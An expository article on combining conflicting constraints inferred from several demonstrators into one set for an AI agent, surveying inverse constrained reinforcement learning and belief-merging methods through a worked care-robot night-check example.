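# Merging conflicting constraints learned from many people into one set for an AI agent

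## One agent, several demonstrators, and constraints that cannot all hold

Merging constraints means combining the prohibitions that several people follow into one set that an AI agent can act on. The problem belongs to value learning, the part of AI alignment research in which an agent estimates what people want, or will not tolerate, from their behaviour. An agent can learn from one person's behaviour that certain actions are off limits. From several people it gets several lists of prohibitions, and it may not be able to obey them all at once. Even if it can, obeying them all may prevent it from doing its job.

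An agent's demonstrators are the people it learns from, and a demonstration is a record of one of them carrying out a task. A constraint is a condition that rules out behaviour regardless of the reward it would bring. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Owners easily forget to write such a rule down because a human helper would already know it. This is why researchers are interested in constraint inference, which estimates from demonstrations which constraints the demonstrator was respecting. If the demonstrator passed up a more rewarding option, something probably ruled it out.

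*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint soft if the agent may sometimes behave in a costly way, as long as the expected cost stays below a threshold. A hard constraint never allows such behaviour. Merging is easiest to describe for hard constraints, because each person either accepts a behaviour or does not.

### Behaviours as strings

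To state the disagreements exactly, we can describe each behaviour by a list of yes-or-no features, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each behaviour is then a string such as 010, and k features give 2ᵏ possible strings. The permitted set of a collection of constraints is the set of all behaviours it allows, so a person's constraints amount to the set of strings that person accepts. Two people who phrase their rules differently but accept the same strings have, for this purpose, the same constraints. A constraint can also ban a feature only under certain conditions. For example, "No camera unless the robot also phones" removes only the strings that have a 1 for the camera and a 0 for the phone.

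The strings omit anything that no feature records. If people care whether the robot knocks before entering, but the designer supplied no feature for knocking, that part of their constraints is lost before merging begins.

Two more terms, profile and integrity constraint, come from belief merging, the branch of logic and computer science that combines conflicting bodies of information. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) uses both. A profile here is the list of all demonstrators' constraint sets, including repeats, so ten nurses with identical constraints count as ten entries. An integrity constraint, written μ, is a condition that the merged result must satisfy whatever the demonstrators think. In the paper's example, the co-owners of a block of flats may want a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park, but building any two of these raises the rent, whatever the owners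 want. For an agent, μ covers physical facts, legal duties and the task itself.

### The night check

A care robot has to check on a patient during the night. It can enter the room (e), switch on a camera there (r), phone the bedside (p), or combine these. Each behaviour is a three-bit string in the order e, r, p, so 100 means entering only and 011 means using the camera and phone together. The fixed requirement μ is that the robot use at least one of the three, which excludes 000 and leaves seven of the eight strings.

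The robot has learned from three demonstrators, Ada, Ben and Cleo. In version 1, each forbids one method of doing the check. Ada never enters a sleeping patient's room, Ben never uses the camera, and Cleo never phones. In version 2, each forbids two methods. Ada rules out entering and the camera, Ben rules out the camera and the phone, and Cleo rules out the phone and entering. Every method now has two people against it, and each person accepts only one.

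| Behaviour (e, r, p) | Satisfies μ? | Who forbids it in version 1 | Who forbids it in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 (nothing) | no | nobody | nobody |
| 100 (enter) | yes | Ada | Ada, Cleo |
| 010 (camera) | yes | Ben | Ada, Ben |
| 001 (phone) | yes | Cleo | Ben, Cleo |
| 110 | yes | Ada, Ben | all three |
| 101 | yes | Ada, Cleo | all three |
| 011 | yes | Ben, Cleo | all three |
| 111 | yes | all three | all three |

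In version 1, any two people are compatible. Ada and Ben could agree on the phone, Ada and Cleo on the camera, and Ben and Cleo on entering. The conflict arises only with all three, because the only string that breaks nobody's rule is 000, which μ excludes. A designer who compared the demonstrators two at a time would miss it. In version 2, two people are enough for a conflict. Ada accepts only the phone and Ben only entering, so no string that satisfies μ suits them both.

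### Keeping every prohibition

The natural first rule is to forbid whatever anyone forbids. If K₁ to Kₙ are the sets of strings that the n demonstrators accept, the agent keeps the strings that lie in all of them and also satisfy μ:

K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ ∩ μ

Enforcing every demonstrator's constraints has several advantages. A guest in a shared house likewise follows the rules of everyone who lives there, without asking which housemate matters most. The agent doesn't have to weight people or judge which constraints are serious, and no demonstrator can complain that it did something they had ruled out. Keeping a prohibition by mistake also seems less harmful than dropping one by mistake, since the agent only loses an option.

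Existing methods also tend to keep everyone's constraints. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) stores a constraint as a set of forbidden situation-action pairs and combines constraints by taking the union of the sets. In belief merging, a basic postulate requires that if everyone's demands are consistent with one another and with μ, the merged result is all of them together.

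Under the rule, a prohibition binds the agent equally whether one person in a hundred holds it or all hundred do. Every demonstrator therefore has a veto, and the number of vetoes grows with each person the agent learns from.

### Contradiction

In both versions of the night check, the rule returns the empty set. This is less helpful than an order to do nothing, because μ excludes even 000, the string for doing nothing, so the robot has no instruction.

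Conflicts like this turn up in the design of real robots. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe ALMI, a prototype care robot that supports a home user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Its rules came from consultation with stakeholders rather than from demonstrations, but the robot still has to satisfy them jointly. One rule tells it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another tells it to call within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, but not to call for four minutes if that person does not assent. If someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a moment later, the rules require the robot to call within two minutes but also forbid it from calling for four.

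### A permitted set too small to use

The same pair of rules has a second defect. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule about falls bars the robot from calling help for the person who most needs it, and the robot can obey by doing nothing. Calinescu and colleagues call this over-restrictiveness, meaning that the rules can all hold but forbid the robot from doing something it is meant to do. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool for lawyers, ethicists and others who write such rules with differing priorities, and it lists overly restrictive rules alongside conflicting ones among the faults to check for.

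Whether a case counts as contradiction or as over-restriction depends on what the designer put into μ. Without μ, version 1 has no contradiction, but the permitted set is {000}, one string out of eight, and the robot stays idle all night. With μ, the permitted set is empty. Writing the robot's purpose into μ therefore turns over-restriction into a contradiction that a program can detect, but only for purposes the designer thought of. Nobody who drafted the rule about falls seems to have considered the unconscious patient.

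A permitted set can also shrink simply because many people contribute constraints, even if none of them is strict. If each of n people independently forbids 5% of all behaviours, the probability that all of them permit a given behaviour is 0.95ⁿ. Slightly less than half of the behaviours remain with 14 people, about 36% with 20, and about 0.6% with 100.

The estimate of 0.95ⁿ depends heavily on the assumption that people's constraints are independent. If 20 people each forbid 5%, the share left open can be anywhere from 95%, when they all forbid the same 5%, to zero, when no two of them overlap. People who do the same job presumably overlap heavily in what they actually forbid, so 0.95ⁿ is too low for them.

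Errors of inference may overlap much less. Kim and colleagues observe that constraint learning typically forbids everything the demonstrator did not do, whether or not it was unsafe. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of this in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, where they tested their method on a small grid of terrain squares. On average it wrongly forbade about 2% of the allowed squares, and the mistakes fell on squares that no demonstrator had visited. If an agent inferred constraints for 100 people separately, with independent errors at that rate, and kept every prohibition, it would leave open 0.98¹⁰⁰ of the allowed squares, or about 13%, even if all 100 people respected the same constraints. The real figure could be lower, because Shah and colleagues also found more false prohibitions when the method had very few demonstrations,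 and one person's data are usually few.

Merging constraints can also create new prohibitions. When the union of several constraints leaves a situation with no allowed action, Scobee and Sastry's procedure also forbids every action that is certain to lead there, and repeats this step until nothing changes. (They treat actions with uncertain outcomes separately.) If one person forbids the left-hand door out of a corridor, another forbids the right-hand door, and these are the only ways on, the agent is forbidden to enter the corridor, although neither person objected to that.

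### Where the question comes from

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour to estimate the reward they seem to be pursuing. Constraint inference grew out of it. Most work with several demonstrators assumes that they agree on what is forbidden. Kim and colleagues assume the safety constraints are the same across tasks. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, learn from a crowd whose members want different things but agree on which actions are unsafe. Shah and colleagues describe aggressive and cautious drivers under the same speed limit.

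The assumption suits walls and speed limits but not the night check, where Ada, Ben and Cleo disagree about the prohibitions themselves. Liu and colleagues list demonstrators with different constraints as a separate problem. The method they describe for it sorts the demonstrators into types and learns a separate constraint for each type, but a robot outside one patient's door needs a single answer.

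Two older theories, belief merging and judgment aggregation, start from the disagreement. Judgment aggregation deals with combining people's yes-or-no judgments on logically connected questions. It began with a puzzle about courts, and List and Pettit (2002) proved its first impossibility theorem in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* compares the two theories and mentions that merging operators, the rules that turn a profile and a μ into one result, can combine goals and norms as well as beliefs.

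That is convenient, but the fit needs some checking. When two sensors disagree about whether a door is open, one of them is wrong, and a good rule may recover the truth. But Ben and Cleo can disagree about whether to forbid the camera without either of them being wrong.

### What should bind the agent

When the agent cannot keep every constraint, it needs a way to decide which ones to treat as binding. In version 1, the robot will break someone's rule whatever it does. Entering breaks only Ada's rule, using the camera breaks only Ben's, and using the phone breaks only Cleo's. The three permitted sets give no reason to prefer one of these over another. In version 2, using any single means breaks two people's rules, and using any combination breaks all three.

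If the robot has inferred the constraints correctly, further demonstrations will not resolve the conflict. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that value learning in general still requires someone to decide whose behaviour the agent should learn from, and that data about what people do cannot settle this, because people can be mistaken about what they ought to do.

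Gabriel also recalls an old idea that rights are claims which individuals hold against the group and which resist aggregation. Ben might avoid the camera because the patient has a right to privacy or because the picture is poor in the dark, and accepts the same four strings in either case. If the reason is privacy, it would be wrong to set the prohibition aside merely because other people do not share it. If the reason is the poor picture, the robot should never have counted it as a constraint.

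## Inferring constraints from demonstrations, pooled or person by person

A robot can see that Ben leaves the camera off, but not why. Constraint inference therefore compares what Ben did with what a person pursuing the same reward would probably have done if nothing were prohibited. Where the two differ, a prohibition may explain the difference.

The comparison needs a model of the task, usually a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A trajectory is one run through the process, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions and may involve chance. Most methods also assume that the agent knows the reward because, as Liu and colleagues explain, many combinations of reward and constraints would otherwise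 account for the same behaviour.

### Scoring a set of prohibitions

Scobee and Sastry use a maximum-entropy model of the demonstrator, in which a person usually takes rewarding trajectories but sometimes takes worse ones. If C is a set of prohibitions and ξ is a trajectory that breaks none of them, its probability in a task without random outcomes is

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)

R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories that C permits, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trajectory that breaks a prohibition has probability zero.

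Adding a prohibition removes terms from Z(C), so every trajectory that is still allowed becomes more probable. But if the prohibition rules out something the demonstrator did, the probability of the whole record drops to zero. The most likely set of prohibitions therefore rules out as much of the expected behaviour as possible without ruling out any demonstration.

For the night check, suppose exp(R) is 6 for the camera (the quickest method), 3 for the phone and 1 for entering the room, ignoring combinations of methods. Without prohibitions, the model predicts the camera on 60% of nights, the phone on 30% and entering on 10%. Ada phones every night. Forbidding the camera raises the predicted probability of phoning from 30% to 75%, and forbidding entry as well raises it to 100%.

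### Adding one prohibition at a time

Each additional candidate doubles the number of possible combinations, so Scobee and Sastry use a greedy search. It starts with no prohibitions and, in each round, prohibits the single state, action or feature whose prohibition removes the most remaining probability. It stops when the best candidate improves the fit by less than a set threshold. After i rounds, the search has removed at least 1 − ((i−1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best possible choice of i prohibitions would remove. This bound is 75% after two rounds and never falls below about 63%.

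The threshold applies to the reduction in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted trajectories are from the observed ones. This reduction equals the average increase in log-probability per demonstration. For Ada, forbidding the camera reduces the divergence by ln(0.75/0.3), or about 0.92, and then forbidding entry reduces it by another 0.29. With a threshold of 0.1, the value Scobee and Sastry chose, the search adds both constraints, but with a threshold of 0.5 it stops after forbidding the camera.

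In version 2 of the night check, Ada does forbid both, so the higher threshold misses one of her constraints. Her demonstrations give little evidence that she refuses to enter, because the model predicted that she would rarely enter even without that constraint. Scobee and Sastry saw the same effect on a 9×9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. Their search found several of the true constraints but missed a ban on diagonal steps up and to the left, which a demonstrator heading for the bottom right corner would rarely take anyway.

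They also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor, after estimating the reward from walks without the obstacle. The search correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it marked only some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three empty squares.

The search can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, which matters a great deal when the demonstrations come from several people. If Ada uses the camera on one night out of a hundred, the search can no longer forbid the camera.

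Later methods relaxed other parts of the set-up. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood but represents the constraint with a neural network so it can handle continuous movement. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) presents a method that learns soft constraints, but only one at a time, and leaves demonstrations from several people to future work.

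### Constraint inference as a game

Kim and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two algorithms. One looks for the policy that earns the most reward while respecting the current constraint. The other looks for a new constraint that this policy violates as much as possible and the demonstrator as little as possible. In symbols, with J(π, f) for the expected total of f when following policy π, they solve

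max over c and λ ≥ 0, min over π:  J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

Here π_E is the demonstrator's policy, r the reward, c the candidate constraint and λ the weight on violating it.

Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints tried during learning leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and violates the true constraint by at most ε̄T more than the demonstrator does. T is the number of steps, and ε̄ is an average error that shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates, but it does not require the demonstrator to be optimal.

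The theorem does not guarantee that the learned constraint is the true one, because two constraints that differ only in places the demonstrator never goes fit the data equally well. This may be harmless for an agent that repeats one person's task, but it is a problem for merging. A merging operator takes each person's whole permitted set as input, including parts the person never needed to visit.

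The multi-task version reduces this ambiguity. It gives each task its own reward and policy, but infers a single constraint that all the policies must satisfy. Someone washing up goes to places that someone making toast does not, so the combined data cover more of the kitchen.

Kim and colleagues' proof that the constraint can be identified exactly requires as many distinct optimal policies as there are state-action pairs, and each policy must reach the constraint's limit. A 6×6 grid with five actions would require 180 policies. They therefore offer a weaker guarantee that, with enough training tasks, the agent does nearly as well as the demonstrators on average, in both reward and safety, on new tasks drawn from the same source. The number of training tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but with the square of the task length.

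In simulation, a four-legged robot learned limits on its speed and position from one task at a time. With few enough candidate constraints, the method recovered both limits almost exactly. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the demonstrator's movements, the method no longer found the exact constraint, but the robot stayed as safe as the demonstrator and earned more reward.

The harder test was a maze with ten tasks, each with a different goal. The robot could pass through the walls but incurred a penalty, and the method had to locate them. Data from a single task produced false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Kim and colleagues then learned a separate constraint for each goal and combined the ten by averaging or taking the maximum, but neither gave a usable map. Learning one constraint from all ten sets of data approximately recovered the walls.

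Taking the maximum is nearly the same as keeping every prohibition. It failed here even though all ten tasks had the same walls, so inference errors alone can make it fail.

### Why unvisited places look forbidden

These errors follow from the formula for P(ξ | C). Forbidding a place that nobody visited never lowers the probability of the data, and raises it whenever the model gave some probability to going there. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the search could choose any set of state-action pairs, it would always do best to forbid every pair outside the demonstrations. Only the restriction to simple prohibitions and the stopping threshold prevent this.

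The game has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues note that policy learning often includes a bonus for randomness, which makes the agent occasionally try every reachable state. The algorithm choosing constraints can then distinguish the agent from the demonstrator by forbidding every state the demonstrator did not visit.

Some methods multiply the probabilities that each step is safe, which Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) criticise as too strict in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. If 49 steps in a 50-step trajectory each have a safety probability of 0.99 and one unfamiliar step has 0.05, the product is about 0.03, so the whole trajectory looks unsafe. Their alternative values each step separately and lets the agent learn to return from unfamiliar states to familiar ones. But it learns a policy without estimating the constraints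 themselves, so it produces nothing a merging operator could use.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn how the system moves, generate trajectories near the demonstrations that would have earned more reward, and treat these as forbidden. This is better evidence of a prohibition than a trajectory's absence from the demonstrations alone, because the demonstrator had a reason to take the higher-reward trajectory. In simulated robot control, the method gave more accurate constraints and safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed data. However, it relies on the demonstrator having done nearly the best thing available. A person who phones out of habit, when the camera would be quicker and acceptable, would still appear to forbid the camera.

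### One constraint set for everyone

A designer learning from several demonstrators has to decide which parts of the model the demonstrators share. Shah and colleagues let preferences differ but assume that everyone has the same constraints. Their method, MOCI, takes a mixed set of trajectories and the number of types of people to look for. It estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each type, and adjusts each type's reward to fit the trajectories assigned to it. It then greedily searches for prohibitions that make the whole set of trajectories more probable. It repeats these steps until the fit stops improving.

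One test used a 6×6 grid with squares of grass, rock, water and ordinary ground. Simulated people walked from the top left corner to the bottom right. Half of them preferred grass and half preferred rock, but nobody could enter the water. Shah and colleagues took ten trajectories from each type, removed the labels and shuffled them. MOCI inferred both preferences and correctly marked the water as forbidden. It also forbade several dry squares, including one of ordinary ground near the top right, because neither type had any reason to walk there.

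On a 5×5 grid, Shah and colleagues compared MOCI with a greedy method descended from Scobee and Sastry's and with the neural-network method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027 for MOCI, 0.25 for the greedy method and 0.36 for the neural network. If each square counts as either 0 or 1, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong square out of 25, and 0.25 means about six.

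Another of Shah and colleagues' tests suggests that most of MOCI's advantage comes from something other than distinguishing two types of people. In 50 runs on mixed data, they compared MOCI when it was allowed two types with MOCI when it was limited to one. The average error was 0.023 with two types and 0.027 with one, a small difference given that the standard deviations were above 0.03. The rate of false prohibitions stayed near 2% either way. The advantage may come from learning the reward, which the greedy baseline takes as given.

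MOCI cannot record differences between people's constraints. It searches for constraints only among states that no demonstrator visited, so if 99 people avoid a place on principle and the hundredth goes there, MOCI does not mark the place as forbidden. It can represent the avoidance only as a preference. Ada's refusal to use the camera becomes a low weight on the camera in the reward for her type, and a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh it.

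Multi-task learning behaves similarly. Kim and colleagues restrict the search to constraints that every demonstrator satisfies, so a prohibition that only some people follow is excluded before the game begins.

### Staying within demonstrated behaviour

A more cautious design treats everything outside the demonstrated range as forbidden. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, describe each policy by its feature totals, such as the expected time spent close to another car. They assume each constraint limits a weighted sum of these totals. If two policies stay within such limits, any weighted average of them does too. The agent may therefore use any policy whose totals lie in the convex hull of the demonstrations, the set of all their weighted averages.

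This method doesn't require knowing what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. If they all respected the same constraints, every policy in the hull is safe. The method forbids a great deal, but Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set would carry this guarantee, because any policy outside the hull would break some constraint consistent with all the demonstrations.

In tests on 10×10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit certain squares, the method always produced safe policies, and with more demonstrations it approached the best safe reward. Methods that learned only a reward broke the limits.

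In a driving simulator, the method needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards at a junction. When the hull was small, the program sometimes could not find any permitted policy, and the car stood still before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward.

Kim and colleagues object that an agent confined to averages of past behaviour cannot generalise much and may do very badly on a new task. The driving results partly answer this. The car learned constraints from demonstrations of left and right turns only, and these let it drive straight safely and with good reward. But driving straight is roughly between turning left and turning right. The agent would have few useful options on a task that is not between the demonstrated ones.

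The guarantee fails when the demonstrators have different constraints. In version 2, Ada always phones and Ben always enters. A policy that alternates between phoning and entering lies in the hull of their demonstrations, but Ada objects to the nights it enters and Ben to the nights it phones, so neither accepts it.

Adding Cleo, who always uses the camera, makes the three demonstrations 001, 100 and 010, with an equally weighted average of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A robot that used all three methods one night in three and did nothing on the other nights would have the same average, so the hull permits it, even though all three people forbid 111 and the fixed requirement μ excludes 000. Using a separate feature for each whole string would remove this policy, but every mixture left in the hull would still break two people's rules every night.

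### A separate constraint set for each type

Qiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, allow the constraints themselves to differ. Their method, MMICRL, sorts trajectories into types by the states and actions they contain. It uses whole trajectories because different people may behave identically at many moments. It then infers a constraint for each type, trains a policy under that constraint, and uses the results to improve the sorting.

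On 7×7 grids with two or three types of people, methods that learned a single constraint set could reproduce only one kind of route, while MMICRL recovered the different types. Qiao and colleagues then used four kinds of simulated robot, each with two types that had opposite constraints. One type was barred from the left of a boundary and the other from the right. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each type broke its own constraint, averaged over three random seeds.

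| Robot | One constraint set for both types | Separate sets (MMICRL) |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% and 50% | 0% and 0% |
| Ant | 0% and 67% | 0% and 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% and 100% | 55% and 28% |
| Walker | 100% and 100% | 31% and 25% |

Forcing a single constraint set on people who disagree can thus fail badly for all of them, as it did for both types of walker. Separate sets did much better, though a violation rate of 55% is far too high for any important use. The method recovered when Qiao and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a fifth of the trajectories in the first round. In a preliminary test on recorded motorway traffic, where one type of car kept at least 20 metres away and the other at least 40, the method inferred mostly correct distances.

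MMICRL assumes that everyone has the same reward and attributes differences in behavior to different constraints. MOCI does the reverse, so each method misses the kind of difference that the other models. If MMICRL received trajectories from the grass-lovers and rock-lovers, it could sort them correctly but then wrongly conclude that grass-lovers have a constraint against rock. It would also infer each type's constraints from only half of the data, which would leave more unvisited squares for it to forbid.

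MMICRL at least keeps the disagreement visible for merging, and its output resembles a profile, except that it lists types rather than people. A designer would have to record how many people belong to each type, or a view held by ninety nurses would count the same as a view held by two. The method also sorts trajectories rather than people, so one person's nights could be split between two types.

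### Pooling before inference or merging after it

The designer's main choice is whether to combine people's data before inferring constraints or to infer each person's constraints and then merge them. In the night check, the two approaches can give opposite answers from the same demonstrations.

The rewards are the same as before, with exp(R) equal to 6 for the camera, 3 for the phone and 1 for entering. Ada phones every night, Ben enters every night and Cleo uses the camera every night. The pooled search can forbid only what nobody did, and somebody used each of the three methods, so it forbids nothing. The person-by-person approach runs Scobee and Sastry's search on each person's demonstrations separately and keeps every prohibition it finds.

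| Threshold | Ada forbids | Ben forbids | Cleo forbids | After keeping every prohibition | Pooled search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | camera, entering | camera, phone | phone, entering | all three methods forbidden | nothing forbidden |
| 0.5 | camera | camera, phone | nothing | only entering allowed | nothing forbidden |

At a threshold of 0.1, the separate searches recover exactly the constraints of version 2. Combining them by keeping every prohibition leaves the robot with no permitted way to do the check, since a method is ruled out if even one person avoids it. The pooled search allows all three methods, even though two of the three people forbid each one, because one person's use of a method is enough to permit it.

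In the row for 0.5, the only method left to the robot is entering, which Ada and Cleo both forbid. Their prohibitions are missing only because entering earns so little that the model gives it a low probability even when it is allowed. Cleo's list is empty for a similar reason. She already uses the most rewarding method, so the search gains too little from forbidding the others. A merging rule given these sets would treat the lack of evidence about Cleo as a sign that she accepts everything.

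More demonstrations reduce false prohibitions only when people do something new. The threshold applies to the average gain per demonstration, so one night of phoning gives the same result as a hundred. If Ada forbids nothing and just prefers the phone, a single night of using the camera would correct the robot's mistaken inference that she forbids it. Until then, the robot cannot distinguish three people with strong habits and no prohibitions from three people who each forbid two methods. The pooled answer is right for the first group and badly wrong for the second.

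Kim and colleagues' maze is the best evidence for pooling, since combining ten separately learned constraints failed and learning from all the data worked. However, the constraints were walls in the maze and water in Shah and colleagues' grid, and both are the same for everyone by construction. If one person walks through a gap, there is probably no wall there for anyone else, at least among people or robots that move in similar ways. Pooling suits this kind of constraint, and its results could go into μ along with the other physical facts. When Ben enters the bedroom, he likewise shows that the door opens and that entering is a possible way to do the check, but the robot needs evidence about Ada to learn whether she would accept it.

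## Finding out why the inferred constraints conflict

When separately learned constraints conflict, the robot's response should depend on the cause. If Ada seems to forbid entering the room only because the robot has seen too little of her work, the robot should gather more evidence about her. If she does object to anyone entering at night, it needs a rule for handling the disagreement.

### Locating the conflict

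A minimal conflicting set is a group of constraints that cannot all hold, but removing any one of them would let the rest hold together. In version 1 of the night check, where μ requires the robot to use at least one method, the only such set is Ada's ban on entering, Ben's ban on the camera and Cleo's ban on the phone.

A program can find a minimal conflicting set if it can test whether a group of constraints is consistent with μ. It starts with a group that fails the test and removes each constraint in turn, putting it back only if the remaining constraints no longer conflict. Suppose a fourth demonstrator, Dan, forbids using the camera and the phone together. The program removes Dan's constraint and leaves it out because the other three still conflict. It then removes Ada's, but puts it back because entering would satisfy both Ben's and Cleo's. Ben's and Cleo's constraints go back in for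 the same reason.

An algorithm called MARCO finds every minimal conflicting set by repeating this shrinking step on groups it has not yet tested. *Tunable Online MUS/MSS Enumeration* (2016) notes that MARCO works for any type of constraint, provided that the program has suitable tests for that type.

The designer also needs to know which constraints the robot would have to give up. A minimal correction set is a group of constraints whose removal resolves every conflict, with nothing removed needlessly. Version 1 has three such sets, each consisting of one person's ban. Every minimal correction set contains at least one constraint from each minimal conflicting set, so a program with a complete list of one kind can work out the other. According to *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (2012), Raymond Reiter seems to have found this relationship first, while studying how to diagnose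 faulty systems. In diagnosis, a correction set is a group of parts that would explain the fault if they were broken.

In version 2, the answer depends on what counts as one constraint. If each person's two prohibitions form a package, any two packages conflict, and the robot has to drop two of the three. If the six prohibitions are separate, the robot can drop just Ada's and Cleo's bans on entering and keep the other four. Separating them preserves more prohibitions, but it may split up ones that a person thinks belong together.

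Separate prohibitions also produce more conflicts to list. Version 2 has eight minimal conflicting sets, each with one ban on entering, one on the camera and one on the phone, but only three minimal correction sets. With ten methods and two people against each, there would be 1,024 conflicting sets and ten correction sets. The CAMUS algorithm finds the correction sets first and derives the conflicting sets from them. In the comparison in *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017), CAMUS was the fastest method on problems where a full list was feasible.

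### How many people a conflict can involve

Checking pairs of people misses the conflict in version 1, so the program may have to check larger groups. For constraints on quantities such as speed, volume or distance from the bed, Helly's theorem often limits how large those groups need to be. The theorem applies to convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. If a finite number of convex sets in d dimensions have no point in common, then some group of at most d+1 of them has no point in common.

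To see why in one dimension, suppose each person accepts a range of speeds, and any two people's ranges overlap. The highest lower limit then cannot exceed the lowest upper limit, because the people who set those two limits have overlapping ranges. Any speed between the two limits suits everyone. With two quantities, such as speed and volume, the program has to check groups of three. For 100 people that means 161,700 groups, which is easy for a computer. The theorem also covers the convex hulls that Lindner and colleagues infer, with one dimension for each feature.

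If μ is convex, it counts as one of the sets, and Version 1 then reaches the limit exactly. Suppose e, r and p can take any values. Ada requires e = 0, Ben requires r = 0, Cleo requires p = 0, and μ requires e + r + p ≥ 1. These are four convex sets in three dimensions. Any three of them share a point, but no point lies in all four.

Many permitted sets are not convex. For example, someone may let the robot pass on either side of the bed but not over it. For arbitrary sets of strings, a minimal conflicting set can have as many members as there are strings that satisfy μ. It cannot have more, because each member must forbid a string that no other member forbids. Seven people could therefore conflict over the night check if each forbade a different one of the seven available strings, even though any six of them could agree.

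### Thin coverage

Some conflicts arise only because the inference wrongly treats things a demonstrator never did as prohibited. One sign of this is that the demonstrator had little reason or opportunity to choose the disputed behaviour.

A designer can test for this by changing the task so that the disputed behaviour becomes worthwhile. If the phone line fails and Ada then enters the room, she does not forbid entering. If she fetches a colleague or skips the check instead, the robot has much stronger evidence that she forbids it.

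### Errors in the inference itself

An inference method can also give wrong results when data is plentiful. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) placed a learner in a simulated world of apple orchards beside a river. The learner watched three experienced agents who followed five norms, and used Bayes' rule to estimate which of 68 possible norms were in force. It adopted any norm that reached a probability of 95%.

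| Share of the episode observed | Real norms that the learner adopted | Adopted norms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 57% | 43% |
| 75% | 79% | 34% |
| 100% | 83% | 32% |

By the end, the learner had adopted about two false norms for every real one. For example, it inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. Agents never broke this rule, but only because they cleaned the river regularly and it never became that dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call rules like this "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The learner also evaluated each norm separately, so evidence for one rule about dirt also counted as evidence for similar rules with other thresholds.

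The table shows that with more observation of the same kind, the learner found more of the real norms, but a larger share of the norms it adopted were false. This pattern distinguishes this kind of error from a simple shortage of data. A designer can look for such errors by running the method on simulated demonstrators who have no constraints, since any prohibition it returns must be a mistake. Demonstrators who work in different surroundings would lead the method to infer different accidental prohibitions, which could then conflict.

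### Different bodies and dynamics

Two people may respect the same constraint but appear to forbid different things because they move differently. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, explain this with a driver who must avoid trees. The failure set F contains the states in which the car has already hit a tree. The backward reachable tube of F also contains every state from which a crash is inevitable, such as being a metre from a trunk at high speed:

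BRT(F) = {s : whatever the driver does, some disturbance leads from s into F}

A disturbance is an outside influence such as wind. The tube depends on the car as well as the trees, because a car with weak brakes has more states from which it cannot avoid a crash.

Qadri and colleagues prove that a perfect driver's demonstrations cannot distinguish the two sets, because the best policies are the same under either constraint. Entering the tube leads to a crash, so a driver who never hits a tree never enters it. The tube also contains the trees, so avoiding the tube means avoiding them.

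They also prove that, under ideal conditions, constraint inference returns the whole tube. The learner compares how often an unconstrained agent and the demonstrator visit each state. A demonstrator who acts slightly at random may visit any state outside the tube but never one inside it, so the comparison marks exactly the tube as forbidden.

To test this, Qadri and colleagues simulated two versions of a car that had to drive around a circular obstacle, one able to accelerate and turn about twice as strongly as the other. For each version, they collected about 200 demonstrations from various starting points and ran Kim and colleagues' game on them. Both learned constraints resembled the tubes that a standard solver computed from the known obstacle, and the less agile car had the larger forbidden region. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to demonstrations that covered too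 few starting points and goals. Covering more would have taken a lot of computation, because the method trains a policy for each task.

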